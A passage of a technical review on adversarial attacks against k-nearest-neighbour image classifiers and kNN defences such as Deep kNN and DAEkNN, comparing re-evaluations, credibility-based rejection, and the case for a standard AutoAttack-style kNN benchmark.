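The closest candidate is ASK, an attack by Wang, Chen and colleagues that compares the input with guide samples from every class. They designed it for network features but also tested it on raw pixels, where they limited the l∞ norm of the perturbation and did not compare ASK with another attack. On MNIST with k = 5, ASK reduced accuracy from 95.5 to 76.4 per cent with pixel changes of up to 40 on the 0–255 scale, and to 70.5 per cent with changes of up to 60. On Fashion-MNIST, it reduced accuracy from 82.3 to 41.2 per cent with changes of up to 60.

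ASK's MNIST result looks weak beside the exact figure for 1-NN, whose accuracy falls to 72.9 per cent when each pixel can change by only 0.1, or about 26 on the same scale. ASK left accuracy higher even though its limit was about one and a half times as large. The difference in k may explain some of this, but a larger k would have to improve robustness a great deal to explain all of it. Without a comparison on the same classifier, ASK's results on raw pixels are not good evidence of how robust kNN is.

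Other recent work addresses different problems. *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes an attack that inserts points into the training set and leaves the test input unchanged. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) gives a condition under which a small change cannot alter a kNN prediction. This condition provides a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distance.

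By 2021, GeoAdEx was a stronger attack than the baseline Sitawarin and Wagner had proposed in 2020, at least on small, mixed datasets. None of the seven datasets in the comparison had more than 54 features, so the results don't show how GeoAdEx would do on MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image. Sitawarin and colleagues themselves conclude that no attack is best on all data.

An evaluator can run several kNN attacks on each input and keep the smallest successful perturbation. If the gradient attack finds perturbations of size 1 and 3 on two inputs and GeoAdEx finds 2 and 2, each attack has a mean of 2, but keeping the smaller perturbation for each input lowers the mean to 1.5. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) studies similar ensembles of minimum-norm attacks that follow a model's gradients.

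## What happened when kNN defences were attacked again?

Some kNN models appeared more robust than adversarially trained networks until they were tested with stronger attacks. In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner attacked plain kNN and three kNN defences on MNIST, using both their 2019 attack and its successor. Two of the seven models they built looked more robust than an adversarially trained network under the older attack, but none did under the newer one. The re-testing had begun in 2019 with Deep kNN.

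### Deep kNN's own adaptive test

In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel tested Deep kNN with their single-guide attack, which alters an image with the aim of matching its first-layer features to those of one image from another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6 per cent of MNIST images with pixel changes of up to 0.3, and on 70.0 per cent of SVHN images with changes of up to 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel still described Deep kNN as robust to the adaptive attacks they had tried, because the altered images that fooled it also tended to look ambiguous, or like the wrong digit, to a person.

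Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt Deep kNN in 2019 and tested it with both the single-guide attack and their own gradient attack. The table gives Deep kNN's accuracy on MNIST, which was 98.83 per cent without an attack.

| Limit on the change | Single guide, first layer | Gradient attack, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ of at most 0.2 | 88.91% | 17.44% |
| l2 of about 3.48 | 50.04% | 0.59% |
| l2 penalty only, no set size | 16.02% (mean change 3.459) | 0.00% (mean change 2.164) |

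An evaluator who ran only the single-guide attack at a limit of 0.2 would have reported that Deep kNN loses ten points of accuracy, when it loses at least 81. At a limit of 0.3, which Papernot and McDaniel had used on MNIST, the gradient attack reduced accuracy to zero. Even the mean attack, which does not use Deep kNN's layers, reduced it to 13.13 per cent, though with a large mean l2 change of 4.408.

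The two attacks in the table also used different optimisers, which may explain part of the gap. The choice of guides probably explains most of it, because the single-guide attack is much harder to carry out than fooling Deep kNN requires.

### Matching a guide and winning a vote

With four layers and 75 neighbours per layer, Deep kNN counts 300 votes. Suppose an attacker changes a "6" so that its neighbours are as follows.

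| Layer | Neighbours labelled "6" | Neighbours labelled "5" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 5 |
| 2 | 45 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 65 |
| 4 | 0 | 75 |
| Total | 125 | 175 |

Deep kNN returns "5" even though the attack failed at the first two layers, by a wide margin at the first. The single-guide attack targets only that first layer, where matching one image's features can require matching tens of thousands of numbers.

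First-layer features respond to simple shapes, so an image whose features match those of a particular "5" tends to look like that "5". The visible changes that Papernot and McDaniel took as a sign of robustness may therefore have come from the goal they gave the attacker. In the 2019 tests, the l∞ gradient attack usually spread its changes over the whole image without altering the digit a person would see.

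The original argument for Deep kNN has the same gap. The argument is that an attacker must make an image resemble the wrong class at every layer, but the label depends only on the total number of neighbours from each class across all layers. Agreement across layers does affect the credibility score, which a defender can use to reject inputs.

### Attacks aimed at the network alone

Papernot and McDaniel also attacked the underlying network with three standard methods and then gave the altered images to Deep kNN. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and BIM keep the change to each image within an l∞ limit, while the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack searches for the smallest l2 change that fools the network. Each cell gives the network's accuracy, then Deep kNN's. GTSRB is a set of traffic-sign photographs.

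| Dataset | FGSM | BIM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.1% / 54.9% | 0.7% / 16.8% | 0.7% / 94.4% |
| SVHN | 9.3% / 28.6% | 4.7% / 17.9% | 4.7% / 80.5% |
| GTSRB | 12.3% / 22.3% | 6.5% / 13.6% | 3.0% / 74.5% |

Deep kNN does well in the CW column because the attack stops as soon as the network makes a mistake. Its images lie just past the network's decision boundary, which differs from Deep kNN's. BIM keeps going after the network is wrong, so its images end up deeper in the wrong class and more of them fool Deep kNN too.

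A slightly larger change would have fooled Deep kNN. In the 2020 tests, CW fooled an ordinary network with a mean l2 change of 1.40, and the new kNN attack fooled Deep kNN on all 100 images with a mean of 1.75, about a quarter more. Deep kNN's accuracy of 94.4 per cent under CW is therefore very weak evidence that it is robust. An attack that minimises the change is a poor test of any model other than its target, because the change is only just large enough to fool the target.

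### The 2020 re-test

Sitawarin and Wagner used one small architecture throughout, with three convolutional layers and a fully connected one, trained on the full MNIST training set. They made a normal version and an adversarially trained version, which learned from changes of size up to 3. Both networks served as reference models and as feature extractors for the defences:

- Deep kNN searched all four layers with k = 75 and cosine distance.
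- The single-layer defence searched the last convolutional layer with k = 5.
- The version of Dubey and colleagues' defence pooled the features of the three convolutional layers, reduced them to 64 dimensions and used k = 50.

The attacks targeted the first 100 test images that each model classified correctly. The distances below are mean l2 norms. Where an attack failed on some images, its percentage success rate is in brackets.

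| Model | Clean accuracy | CW | 2019 attack | 2020 attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 98.78% | 1.3970 | – | – | – |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.47% | 2.8263 | – | – | – |
| Plain kNN, k = 5 | 96.71% | – | 3.3185 (97%) | 2.1869 | 34% |
| Deep kNN, normal features | 98.77% | – | 1.9933 | 1.7539 | 12% |
| Deep kNN, adversarially trained features | 97.73% | – | 2.6792 | 2.4632 | 8% |
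| Single layer, normal features | 99.10% | – | 2.0964 (94%) | 1.5184 | 28% |
| Single layer, adversarially trained features | 98.71% | – | 2.9345 (97%) | 2.2992 | 22% |
| Dubey and colleagues, normal features | 98.38% | – | 2.0057 | 1.2606 | 37% |
| Dubey and colleagues, adversarially trained features | 96.80% | – | 2.6985 | 2.3979 | 11% |

Plain kNN, which needs no training, is the most robust model in the table under the 2019 attack. It beats the adversarially trained network, the best-known defence, by 17 per cent, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher too. Under the 2020 attack, it falls 23 per cent behind the network. The single-layer defence on adversarially trained features goes from 4 per cent ahead of the network to 19 per cent behind.

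The defence by Dubey and colleagues on normal features drops furthest. It goes from 44 per cent above the undefended network to 10 per cent below it when attacked again, so adding the defence appears to have made the network easier to fool.

The order among the defences changes as well. With adversarially trained features, the single-layer defence ranks first under the 2019 attack, Dubey and colleagues' second and Deep kNN third. The 2020 attack reverses this order. With normal features, Deep kNN again moves from last to first. The older attack overstated the distances by different amounts for different models, so scaling all its results down would not have corrected them. A weak attack can therefore mislead even an evaluator who only wants to rank kNN defences.

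Plain kNN, Deep kNN and the single-layer defence all still took larger changes to fool than the undefended network. The defences on adversarially trained features were also between 0.3 and 2.2 percentage points more accurate on clean images than the network that supplied those features. A user who cares mostly about clean accuracy might prefer the single-layer defence, at 98.71 per cent, to that network, at 96.47 per cent, even though smaller changes can fool the defence. As far as the measurements go, the re-test refutes the claim of greater robustness, but it doesn't show that the defences are useless.

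### How far to trust these comparisons

The drop in mean distance from the older attack to the newer one is the firmest result, because the smaller distances are valid upper bounds even if the experiment has other flaws. If anything, the table understates the drop for the three models on which the 2019 attack sometimes failed, since a failed attack presumably adds nothing to the mean.

Comparisons between models are less certain, partly because of the sample size. The paper gives no margins of error, but they can be roughly estimated from an earlier paper by Sitawarin and Wagner. A similar adversarially trained network in that paper kept 89, 76 and 48 per cent accuracy at distances of 1, 2 and 3, which implies a standard deviation of about 1 between images. The mean of 100 images would then have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.2, and the difference between two such means would have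 a margin of nearly 0.3. The adversarially trained network's lead over the seven kNN models ranges from 0.36 to 1.57, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The difference between the undefended network and Dubey and colleagues' defence on normal features is only 0.14. Distances vary less between images for an undefended network, but a similar estimate still gives a margin of about 0.15. The defence therefore showed no benefit on normal features, but it is uncertain whether it did harm. An image-by-image comparison could resolve this, since the two models faced nearly the same images, but the paper reports only means.

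The reference networks were attacked with CW, a different attack from the one used on the kNN models, and CW also gives only an upper bound. A better attack on the adversarially trained network could lower its 2.8263. The attack would have to find changes 13 per cent smaller to match the figure for Deep kNN on the same features, and 19 per cent smaller to match the single-layer defence. That is possible, but better attacks may lower the kNN figures more. Researchers had worked on attacking neural networks for years, while the 2020 kNN attack was new, and GeoAdEx later outperformed it on several small datasets. The exact mean for 1-NN on MNIST is 1.491, well below the 2.1869 found here for k = 5, though the larger k may account for some of the difference.

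The re-test of Dubey and colleagues' defence needs the most cautious interpretation. Their system searched up to 50 billion web images for neighbours of natural photographs, but the re-test used 60,000 handwritten digits instead. Sitawarin and Wagner wrote their own version of the defence and tried only uniform weights, which give each neighbour's prediction equal influence. They also gave the attacker complete knowledge of the system, and Dubey and colleagues had already reported that the defence breaks under that condition.

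Sitawarin and Wagner accept that they can't conclude the scheme must fail on ImageNet, the large photograph collection its designers tested it on. One reason they give is that they "performed a careful search" over settings such as the layers and k. A careful search would strengthen the negative result, so the sentence is probably missing a "not".

### A defence re-tested by its own designers

Sitawarin and Wagner introduced the single-layer defence in 2019. They reported that replacing the last step of an adversarially trained network with kNN raised the mean distance on MNIST from 2.91 to 3.04. When the feature extractor was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images without labels, the mean distance was 3.07. They presented these results as better than those of the best published defences.

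Their attack simplified the one they had published for Deep kNN. They dropped the threshold that imitates the vote, because it made no noticeable difference, and pulled the image's features towards those of the guide samples. This goal again requires more than a majority of neighbours. They admitted that the attack probably did not find the smallest changes, but they knew of no other that was both reliable and fast.

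The gradient attack was checked against a boundary attack, which uses only the model's labels and no gradients. For kNN on a network trained against l∞ changes, the check exposed a serious error. The gradient attack had struggled to find adversarial examples, but the boundary attack found them at a mean distance of about 2.0 on the first 100 test images. The gradient attack did better than the boundary attack on the autoencoder's features, and the two performed about equally on average on the network trained against l2 changes.

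Two attacks can agree because both fall short of the true minimum by similar amounts, so that agreement did not show that either attack was near it. A year later, the new attack reached 2.30 on a model of the same type, 24 per cent below the original 3.04, though the models differed in k (75 in the original, 5 in the re-test) and in their adversarial training. The boundary attack was also slow and sometimes failed. Beating another attack would have been useful evidence that the other attack was weak, but failing to beat it was poor evidence that the other attack was strong.

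The largest gain that Sitawarin and Wagner claimed for this defence was on CIFAR-10, where kNN raised an adversarially trained network's mean l2 distance from 1.24 to 2.30. Their 2020 re-test did not include CIFAR-10, but the later ASK attack fooled kNN on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 features far more often than older attacks. Those experiments limited the l∞ norm of the perturbation, so they don't give a corrected l2 distance, but they are a good reason to doubt the claimed gain.

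One variant in the same paper has some protection against future attacks. It uses 1-NN on features from a network designed so that the features of two images are never farther apart than the images themselves. The triangle-inequality bound for 1-NN, computed on the features, is therefore also a lower bound on how much an attacker must change the image to change the prediction.

On MNIST, this bound averaged 0.86, and clean accuracy was 97.01 per cent. The bound guaranteed the label against changes of up to 0.5 for 80 per cent of test images, and up to 1 for 36 per cent. The heuristic attack needed a mean change of 1.82. A better attack may lower that figure but cannot bring it below 0.86, provided the trained network does keep distances from growing. None of the defences in the 2020 table has a comparable guarantee.

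### Rejecting inputs with low credibility

The first results for rejecting inputs with low credibility were encouraging. Papernot and McDaniel found a mean credibility of 6 per cent for pictures of letters given to the MNIST model, and 9 per cent for digits rotated by 45 degrees. The network's own confidence on these inputs was above 30 per cent. But no attacker had altered either set of inputs to raise its credibility.

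In their 2019 paper on Deep kNN, Sitawarin and Wagner tried a threshold of 0.1. It reduced accuracy on clean MNIST images from 98.83 to 91.15 per cent and still let through 28 per cent of the adversarial examples made with an l∞ limit of 0.2 and 43 per cent of those made with a limit of 0.3. Combined with the attack's success rates, these figures mean that the attacker got a wrong answer accepted for about 23 per cent of all test images at 0.2 and about 42 per cent at 0.3, compared with 81 and 99 per cent without the threshold.

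Clean accuracy falls because credibility ranks each input against the calibration images. About one clean image in ten will be among the tenth with the most dissent, so a threshold of 0.1 rejects up to about 10 per cent of clean images. Accuracy fell by slightly less than that, probably because Deep kNN already got some of the rejected images wrong. Sitawarin and Wagner expected a larger loss on SVHN and traffic signs, where more clean images score low. If the calibration images resemble the test images, the loss at a threshold of 0.1 should stay near 10 per cent there too, so their concern applies mainly to higher thresholds.

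The attack that produced these adversarial examples searched for small changes and did not take credibility into account. A small change tends to give the wrong label only a narrow lead among the neighbours. Suppose 160 of an altered image's 300 neighbours have the wrong label and 140 the correct one. Deep kNN misclassifies the image, but hardly any calibration image has as many as 140 neighbours whose labels differ from its own, so the credibility is close to zero and the defender rejects the image. If a tenth of the calibration images have 30 or more such neighbours, the attacker has to reduce the number of correctly labelled neighbours from 140 to 30 to reach a credibility of 0.1.

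Once a defender adds a rejection rule, an attack succeeds only if the system both mislabels the input and accepts it. An attack that ignores the rule stops too early and produces images that are easy to reject, which makes the rule look better than it is. In 2019, allowing larger l2 changes was enough to show this. With changes of about the same l2 size (around 3.4), the gradient attack's successful images had a mean credibility of 0.38, compared with 0.10 for the l∞ attack at 0.2.

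In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner came closer to a proper test by having the attack save an image only if a minimum share of its neighbours belonged to the target class.

| Requirement | Credibility | Mean l2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | Very low | 1.7539 |
| About 98% of neighbours from the target class | At least 0.275 | 3.3920 |
| All neighbours from the target class | 1 | 4.0323 |

The first row is for Deep kNN on normal features; the paper does not specify the features for the other two, but they were presumably the same. At 3.39, people could clearly see the change, and the image had begun to look like the target class. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore thought credibility might be a good way to filter out l2 adversarial examples on MNIST, but warned that a better attack or a better choice of guides could prove them wrong.

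A defender who required a credibility of 0.275 might have to reject about a quarter of clean images, while the adversarially trained network had to answer every query, so their result may be less strong than it looks beside the network's 2.83. A fair comparison would also let the network reject its least confident answers, up to the same share of clean images. The paper also gives no distance for the more practical threshold of 0.1, which should lie between 1.75 and 3.39.

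The attack was only partly adapted to the defence. Its loss still fell to zero once the chosen guides were inside the threshold, so nothing pushed the image towards 98 per cent agreement. Sitawarin and Wagner had suggested in 2019 that more guides, more steps and a smaller threshold might raise credibility. An attack whose loss included the required agreement could well find changes smaller than 3.39.

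The two papers' measurements of credibility are compatible, although their conclusions seem to disagree. The 2019 paper calls credibility ineffective without a large loss of clean accuracy. Its l∞ attack at 0.2 made changes with a mean l2 size of 3.48, close to the 3.39 required for high credibility in the 2020 paper. An l∞ attack spreads its changes thinly over the whole image, where people hardly notice them, while an l2 attack often adds or removes parts of strokes. The argument that a credible adversarial example must be a visibly different digit therefore holds only for l2 attacks, and Sitawarin and Wagner limited their claim to those attacks.

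### Tests of later defences

In *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, Wang, Chen and Hero (2021) proposed DAEkNN, a successor to Deep kNN. It takes features from an adversarially trained network and, at each chosen layer, looks for the input's neighbours among both clean training images and adversarial versions of them. The set whose neighbours lie closer to the input gets more weight in the vote.

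They tested it with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which, much like BIM, makes repeated small changes within an l∞ limit. The limits were 80 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10, on the 0–255 scale. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then under attack.

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 99.06% / 0% | 92.24% / 0.06% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.4% / 62.28% | 85.56% / 31.62% |
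| Deep kNN | 98.78% / 0.06% | 91.78% / 0.06% |
| DAEkNN | 97.9% / 68.26% | 78.44% / 50.48% |

The attack increased the error of the network's own output and did not target the neighbour search. This is a direct white-box attack on the two networks, but for DAEkNN it is an attack on a different classifier that shares the same features. DAEkNN's 19-point lead over the adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect how poorly the attack targeted DAEkNN.

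The attack did reduce Deep kNN's accuracy to 0.06 per cent, so an indirect attack can succeed when the features are fragile. But this is little evidence of how close the attack came to the worst case on more robust features. A version of DAEkNN without the adversarial neighbours, which is effectively ordinary kNN on adversarially trained features, kept 46.66 per cent accuracy. ASK, which does target the neighbours, left similar CIFAR-10 models with about 35 to 37 per cent at the same limit. The networks may differ, but if DAEkNN lost as much accuracy under ASK, most of its lead would disappear.

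The reference model was also at a disadvantage on CIFAR-10. Its adversarial training used changes of up to 4, while the test and DAEkNN's stored adversarial images used changes of up to 8. Training it with changes of up to 8 would have made the comparison fairer. Wang, Chen and Hero left other types of attack to future work, although Sitawarin and Wagner had published a suitable one a year earlier.

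A recent test on foundation-model features does target the neighbour search. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, studied a detector that looks for defects in photographs of industrial products. It divides a picture into patches, computes their features with DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, and measures each patch's distance to its nearest neighbour in a memory bank of patches from a few pictures of faultless products. The picture's score is the mean of the largest 1 per cent of these distances. The detector therefore uses one neighbour per patch, although the paper uses k for the number of reference pictures.

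Khan and Krawczyk found the gradient of the nearest-neighbour distance too noisy to follow because the nearest patch keeps changing. They trained a small network, the DistanceProbe, to use a patch's features to predict this distance, and ran PGD on its predictions. The attacker tries to raise the scores of normal patches and lower those of defective ones.

They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random defective picture scores higher than a random normal one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The attack allowed changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. With four reference pictures, it lowered AUROC on three sets of product photographs: from 97.5 to 25.8 per cent on MVTec-AD, from 91.2 to 24.9 on VisA and from 78.7 to 32.1 on MPDD. The undefended detector now usually scored a defective picture as more normal than a faultless one, so the attack almost certainly reached the neighbour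 search.

Like AdvKNN's stand-in, the DistanceProbe may be less accurate on attacked patches than on clean ones. Khan and Krawczyk trained it on normal pictures and found that its ranking of patches agreed well with the true distances (correlation above 0.85). They expect it to be faithful near clean patches, but an attack moves patches away from there. An attacker could also use the detector's true output, because unlike a kNN vote it is a distance that varies smoothly until the nearest patch changes. A natural further test would be an attack that follows this distance and looks up the neighbours again every few steps, as Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 attack does.

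Khan and Krawczyk then added two defences. One scores several slightly shifted copies of the picture and takes the median, and the other is a small network that tries to restore altered features. They tested the defended detector with the original PGD attack and with an adaptive attack that averages its gradient over ten random shifts and passes it through the restoring network. The table gives the defended detector's AUROC for whole pictures and its PRO for regions, which measures how well it locates the defect.

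| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary PGD | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | AUROC | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| MVTec-AD | PRO | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| VisA | AUROC | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| VisA | PRO | 72.1% | 79.1% |
| MPDD | AUROC | 59.4% | 55.4% |
| MPDD | PRO | 59.2% | 52.1% |

In three of the six rows, the adaptive attack did less damage than the ordinary one. An attacker who knows everything about a defence can still use the simpler attack, so full knowledge should never make an attack weaker. When it does, the adaptive attack has probably not found the best changes available. Khan and Krawczyk write that holding up under this attack rules out gradient obfuscation (gradient masking), but the VisA results don't support a conclusion that firm.

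The adaptive attack also reverses one of their comparisons. They report that the defended detector beats PatchGuard, an adversarially trained detector that uses the full training set, by 76.2 to 68.3 per cent AUROC on MVTec-AD, but the 76.2 was measured under ordinary PGD, which ignores the two added defences. Under the adaptive attack, the defended detector scores 67.1 per cent, slightly below PatchGuard.

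## Should there be a standard kNN attack for robustness claims?

Wang, Chen and Hero tested DAEkNN with an attack on the underlying network, and Khan and Krawczyk built a new attack for their own detector. If the field had a standard kNN attack, both papers could have reported at least one result comparable with other work. Such an attack would be useful as a minimum test that could refute weak claims of robustness, although passing it wouldn't confirm a strong claim.

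### The proposals

Sitawarin and Wagner hoped that their 2020 attack "can be used as a new baseline" for testing kNN and its variants. Yang and colleagues offered their region-based attack and pruning defence as "good generic baselines" for a wider family of classifiers, which includes decision trees and random forests. They argued that researchers who test neural networks already had gradient attacks that work on almost any network, while attacks on these other classifiers had usually targeted one type at a time.

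A team that supplies both a defence and the test for it has a conflict of interest. The conflict does little harm at k = 1, where the region-based attack is exact, but an independent test is more important at larger k, where Yang and colleagues used an approximation.

### Why a shared test would help

Published results for kNN defences are hard to compare because they use different measures. Papernot and McDaniel reported how often an l∞ attack fooled Deep kNN, Sitawarin and Wagner reported mean l2 distances, and Wang, Chen and Hero reported accuracy under an l∞ limit. The defences can't be ranked from these figures, especially since a weak attack can reverse a ranking.

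A standard would also take the choice of attack away from the designers of a defence, who benefit most from a weak one. Even a designer acting in good faith, after months of work on a defence, may stop looking for better attacks once the results look good. Running a strong attack is fairly practical on small datasets, since the 2020 attack took about five minutes for 100 images on plain kNN and its code is public.

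The alternative to a standard attack is to wait for volunteers to test each claim. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier website, RobustML, that collected claims about defences together with outside evaluations but ran no baseline attack of its own. The site fell out of date because too few outside evaluations arrived. Far fewer people work on kNN defences than on neural networks, so volunteers would probably leave even more of those claims untested.

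### The precedent from neural networks

Neural networks have had a standard attack since 2020. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn. Each attack runs only on the images for which the previous ones failed to fool the network, and the user has no settings to tune.

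1. Auto-PGD (APGD) follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, each time going back to the best point found so far.
2. A second APGD attack uses the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the correct class's lead over a rival by another gap between scores. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
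3. The FAB attack looks for the smallest successful change, using a linear approximation of the border between two classes.
4. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if the model's scores move the right way. It needs no gradient.

The DLR loss protects against an accidental form of gradient masking. If a network multiplies all its scores by 1,000, its predicted labels stay the same, but the cross-entropy gradient can shrink to zero. The factor cancels out in the DLR loss.

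Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers. All but one had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The following two CIFAR-10 models show why they combined several attacks. All figures are percentages, and each pixel value could change by at most about 8 on the 0–255 scale.

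| Accuracy | Network with a modified training loss | k-Winners-Take-All network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.52 | 79.28 |
| Under attack, as first reported | 31.4 | 52.4 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 89.48 | 39.99 |
| APGD, DLR | 0.00 | 32.34 |
| FAB | 0.00 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 35.82 | 20.44 |
| All four together | 0.00 | 18.50 |

An evaluator who used only the cross-entropy attack would have measured 89 per cent robust accuracy on the first network, whose true robust accuracy is zero. The k-Winners-Take-All network keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its predictions jump as the input changes, somewhat like a kNN vote. FAB fooled it on no images, and the attack that uses no gradients did best.

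RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It fixes the datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) and the size of the permitted changes, and its maintainers run the attack themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard has 186 adversarially trained models in four categories. The most robust CIFAR-10 model keeps 75.28 per cent accuracy under l∞ changes of up to 8, compared with 66.56 per cent for the top model reported by Croce and colleagues. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so the leaderboard may be growing more slowly than before.

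Bunzel also found that RobustBench lists each model's clean accuracy but not that of a comparable undefended network. For the CIFAR-10 models in the l∞ category, clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points below that of an undefended network with the same or a similar architecture. A kNN standard that fixed only the attack would have the same omission, and designers could still choose a reference model that makes their defence look better.

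### What AutoAttack can do with a kNN vote

RobustBench accepts only models that have generally non-zero gradients, make deterministic predictions and run no optimisation loop when classifying an input. A plain kNN vote fails the first condition. Croce and colleagues explain that no standard test works reliably across models that break these rules, and they promise to lift the restrictions if such a test appears. A reliable kNN attack could therefore allow kNN defences onto the leaderboard.

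AutoAttack's two APGD attacks and FAB cannot use a kNN vote because its gradient is zero. Square Attack can run if the classifier returns vote shares, but they give it little guidance. With k = 5, the correct class can have only zero to five votes, and most small changes to the image don't change the count. Deep kNN's 300 votes give a finer scale. With k = 1, there is only a label, so Square Attack can only guess.

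An evaluator can get around this for 1-NN by replacing the vote with distances. Each class's score is the negative squared distance from the input to the nearest stored point of that class. The class with the highest score is the one 1-NN would choose, so the labels stay the same, but the scores have gradients. All four attacks can then run on a problem with ten classes.

In the two-point example, with A at (0, 0), B at (2, 0) and the input at (0, 4), A scores −16 and B scores −20. At any position (u, v), B's score minus A's is 4u − 4. This difference is linear in u and doesn't depend on v, so FAB's linear approximation is exact, and FAB moves the input 1 unit right to the border. The straight-line attack moves it 2.24 units to reach the border.

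The choice of loss still matters. If the nearest point of the correct class is at squared distance 30 and the nearest point of a wrong class is at 50, the cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes, as it does in the substitute attack of Papernot and colleagues. The DLR loss avoids this because it doesn't depend on the scale of the distances. With a third class at squared distance 60, its simplest form gives −20/30, and dividing all the distances by 100 doesn't change that value.

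For k = 3 and two classes, the evaluator can score each class by the distance from the input to its second-nearest point, since the class whose second point is closer has at least two of the three votes. But AutoAttack's version of the DLR loss needs at least four classes, so the evaluator would have to replace it in the two-class case. With more classes and k above 1, the distance score does not always match the vote. For instance, a class can win with two votes out of five if the other three go to different classes.

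These scores would make AutoAttack usable on some kNN models. Its search could still stop at a local optimum, so someone would first have to compare its results with the exact distances for 1-NN.

### The case against a fixed attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their work on thirteen defences that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Some of their strategies worked on several defences, but none would have been enough for all thirteen. They also found that designers often reuse an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. A standard attack could encourage this habit by making the reused attack look sufficient.

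One of their strategies shows how poorly an attack can transfer. They got past many detectors of adversarial examples by altering an image until its features at some inner layer matched those of a natural image from another class. Papernot and McDaniel's single-guide attack on Deep kNN uses much the same idea, but it was far weaker than an attack designed only to win the vote.

Sitawarin and Wagner had to adapt their own attack to each defence they tested. AutoAttack needs only a model that returns scores and gradients. For a kNN attack, the evaluator also has to know which points the defence stores, which features it searches and how it turns neighbours into a prediction. A kNN standard would therefore have to be a template that evaluators complete for each defence, which leaves room for mistakes and for choices that suit the evaluator.

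Designers can also tune a defence to a known attack, even without meaning to. Suppose a designer is choosing between k = 5 and k = 50, and the true mean distance is 2.0 for both. If the standard attack finds 2.1 at k = 5 and 2.6 at k = 50, the designer will pick k = 50 and report 2.6, but the score is higher only because the attack works worse at that setting. The more settings the designer tries, the larger the overestimate is likely to be. Croce and colleagues invite outside evaluators to submit adaptive attacks to RobustBench partly to limit this kind of overfitting.

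Attacks also go out of date. Soon after the 2020 kNN attack appeared, GeoAdEx found smaller changes than it did on several small datasets. AutoAttack has lasted better. *Adversarial Frontiers* compares it with new ensembles of attacks that search for the smallest successful change. The paper selects the ensembles using 17 defended networks and tests them on another 13, with 1,000 images per network. The table gives the results for those 13 at the radius AutoAttack normally uses, with the ensembles limited to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image.

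| Norm | Networks on which the ensemble did at least as well | Mean difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower with the ensemble |
| l2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower with the ensemble |
| l∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points lower with AutoAttack |

For l∞, the norm in most robustness claims, AutoAttack is still slightly better. For l2, AutoAttack's largest error in this group was on an ImageNet model, which kept 20.3 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5 per cent under the ensemble. A 4.8-point error could change the order of closely matched models, but it is much smaller than the errors of more than 30 points that AutoAttack exposed in 2020.

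The choice of radius caused larger problems. When *Adversarial Frontiers* varied the size of the permitted l2 changes, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. A standard that tests only one radius can therefore give a misleading ranking even if its attack is nearly perfect.

### A test that can only refute

These objections count against treating a standard attack as proof of robustness. Croce and Hein never proposed that; they called AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences. Even a flawed attack can refute a robustness claim if it succeeds, but its failure shows only that it did no better than the attacks already tried.

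The k-Winners-Take-All network illustrates both outcomes. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50 per cent, which was enough to refute the reported 52.4 but still overstated its robustness. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had done much better than the gradient attacks, a sign of gradient masking. They ran it again from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40 per cent.

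A later version of AutoAttack displays a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks achieve. RobustBench marks such results as potentially unreliable. It also lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found in a separate column, so a stronger attack can correct an entry without replacing the standard test. A kNN standard could include both the warning and the separate column.

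Tramèr and colleagues raise a harder objection to the idea that a public tool would fix poor evaluations. They broke all thirteen defences with techniques that were already well known, and concluded that the problem lay in how designers used their tools. For kNN, however, good tools were lacking. Papernot and McDaniel had no strong published attack on Deep kNN to run in 2018, and Sitawarin and Wagner knew of no attack on their 2019 defence that was both fast and reliable. A shared attack would therefore probably help kNN defences more than it would have helped those thirteen.

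On balance, the case for a minimum test is strong if designers must also attack the specific defence. No single kNN attack is best in every case, so the test should combine several, as AutoAttack does.

### One attack, many implementations

A standard also has to specify the code. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested 102 attacks on nine neural networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They gave every attack the same budget of forward and backward passes, and their software saved the smallest successful change from the whole run, even if the attack itself would have returned a later, larger one.

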